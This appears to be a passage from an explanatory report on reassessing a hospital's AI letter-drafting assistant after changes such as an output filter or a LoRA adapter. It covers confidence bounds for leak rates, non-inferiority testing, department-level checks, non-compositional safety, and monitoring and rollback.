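The hospital found no leaks in 3,000 drafts, so it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If it sends 400 letters a day, there could still be almost three leaks a week. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 drafts without a leak, or 750 days' worth of letters. Reusing an old privacy finding can therefore save a lot of work.

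The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 drafts had been ten versions of one letter about each of 300 patients, they might count as little more than 300 independent cases, and the limit would be closer to 1 per cent. If the hospital had found a single leak in 3,000 independent drafts, the limit would be 0.16 per cent.

The hospital can accept a small loss of accuracy. It can use a non-inferiority test, like the one for the patient monitor's sensitivity, to check that any loss stays within a margin agreed beforehand. Lee and colleagues write the requirement as Δ ≤ δ, where Δ is the loss and δ is the margin, and it must be shown at a stated level of confidence. They apply it to a government trial in which a model replaced one of two people scoring companies' bids. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the question was whether a person and a model did at least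 as well as two people.

If b cases got worse, c cases got better and the hospital tested n cases, the upper limit on the loss at 95 per cent confidence is roughly

(b − c) / n + 1.645 × √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

Suppose the hospital's doctors will accept a loss of at most 1 percentage point in the share of requests that get a usable draft. When the hospital runs the filter on the stored drafts, the filter withholds 18 of the 2,850 usable ones. The loss is 18/3,000, or 0.6 points, and its upper confidence limit is 0.83 points, so the filter passes. With only 500 drafts and the same rate of loss, the limit would have been about 1.2 points and the filter would have failed.

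No doctor has to read anything for this test, because doctors judged the same drafts in the original assessment. The filter only sorts them.

Lee and colleagues' pattern for updates uses a weaker criterion, requiring only that the new version show no statistically significant degradation. A developer can meet this by running a test too small to detect the damage. If the hospital's filter withheld 2 per cent of usable drafts overall, there would be a 13 per cent chance that it withheld none in a test of 100.

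The hospital also has to look at each department separately. Suppose 9 of the 18 withheld drafts came from psychiatry, which had only 150 usable drafts in the test. Psychiatrists would lose 6 per cent of their usable drafts, while the other departments would lose 0.3 per cent. The filter may be reacting to words such as "overdose". After adjusting it, the hospital should test it on more psychiatric letters, because even if the filter withheld none of 150 usable drafts, that would only show that the loss is below 2 per cent.

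Finally, the hospital has to check whether the filter catches dangerous drafts. Doctors could insert dangerous advice into 300 drafts. If the filter withholds all of them, its miss rate for advice of that kind is below about 1 per cent, though the model's own mistakes may be harder to recognise than the inserted ones.

### Replacing the filter with an adapter

Suppose the hospital instead trains a LoRA adapter that makes dangerous advice less likely, and keeps it on for every letter. The adapter can change any word of any draft, so the stored drafts no longer show what the assistant writes.

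*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that an update that keeps its interface contract may need only local reassessment, whereas a changed boundary may invalidate several claims in the safety case that depend on it. The filter acts only on finished drafts, but the adapter changes how the model turns notes into a draft, and most of the hospital's findings depend on that step.

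The hospital now has to generate 3,000 new drafts and ask doctors to judge them, which takes 200 hours at four minutes per draft. It has to search for leaks again, because the adapter may have memorised details from the letters in its training data. It also has to compare the departments again. Response time probably changes little, unless the adapter makes the drafts longer. The finding about where patient data go is easier to keep than it was with the filter, because no additional server receives the letters.

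The accuracy test also needs more cases, because the adapter can make usable drafts unusable and unusable drafts usable. Suppose it spoils 78 drafts and fixes 60. The net loss is 18 drafts, the same as with the filter, but the larger number of changes makes the estimate less certain. The upper limit rises to 1.24 percentage points, so the adapter fails. If drafts kept changing at the same rates, the hospital would need about 7,800 of them, or 520 hours of doctors' time, to bring the limit down to 1 point.

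A gate would reduce this work by deciding from each patient's notes whether to use the adapter. If it skips the adapter for 2,910 of the 3,000 patients, the earlier findings about those patients' drafts still hold, and doctors would have to read only 90 new drafts. But if they found no leaks in those 90, they could conclude only that the leak rate with the adapter on is below about 3.3 per cent.

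### When to repeat the whole assessment

For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests after minor changes. A change to the robot's core behaviour, its physical authority or its exposure to hazards may require a new evaluation of the whole system. For the hospital's assistant, a full reassessment would make sense in these situations:

- A layer alters the model's calculation for every draft, as the adapter without a gate does.
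- The assistant gets a new purpose, new users or more authority. For example, it might start sending letters without a doctor's signature.
- The hospital no longer knows which version of the base model it is using, for example after an unannounced update.
- An assumption behind many of the findings turns out to be false, such as the assumption that doctors read the drafts.
- A serious incident reveals a danger that the original assessment didn't consider.
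- Several parts change together. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that safety properties verified for individual updates may not survive when developers combine them, especially if memory, model parameters, tools and permissions all change.

### Interactions that nobody listed

Change-impact analysis covers only the connections someone has thought of. Suppose the filter withholds a psychiatric letter because it mentions an overdose. A hurried doctor deletes the word from the notes and tries again. The new draft passes, and the family doctor never learns about the overdose. The model and the filter both worked as specified, but the hospital's table has no row for rewritten notes. Kroll and colleagues have this kind of accident in mind when they say that safety can't be established component by component.

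*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalises the objection. If a forbidden result requires two abilities and two agents have one each, each agent is safe alone, but together they can produce the result. Spera found steps that required several abilities at once in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks involving multiple tools. Most such steps are ordinary, such as booking a flight only after getting a price and a visa check, so the figure isn't the share of tasks that were dangerous. The proof shows that checking each part separately isn't enough, but Spera's own method can check a combination if someone supplies all the rules. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

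A full reassessment can also miss unknown interactions, because it covers a limited number of cases. If the hospital tested the whole assistant on another 3,000 sets of stored notes, it still wouldn't discover that doctors rewrite their notes after a refusal. A trial with doctors using the system for real work might reveal this.

People who favour targeted reassessment therefore add monitoring and rollback. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording each release or rollback against the complete configuration, which helps the owner identify which combination was running when something went wrong. The hospital could first run the filter without acting on its decisions, then switch it on in one department and track withheld drafts, repeated attempts and later corrections. If a problem appears, the hospital can switch the filter off and return to the assistant it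 originally assessed, though doctors who have become less careful may take longer to change back.

Monitoring works best for problems that are common and easy to notice. If an interaction spoils one letter in 2,000 and the department sends 40 letters a day, a 30-day trial has only a 45 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled letter, and somebody would still have to notice the error.

Rollback can also come too late. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It also cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after it released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The hospital can limit such damage by introducing the filter one department at a time.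 But it can't recall a letter that a family doctor has already acted on, so it should test letters about high-risk drugs end to end before releasing the filter, even if the analysis finds no way for the filter to affect them.
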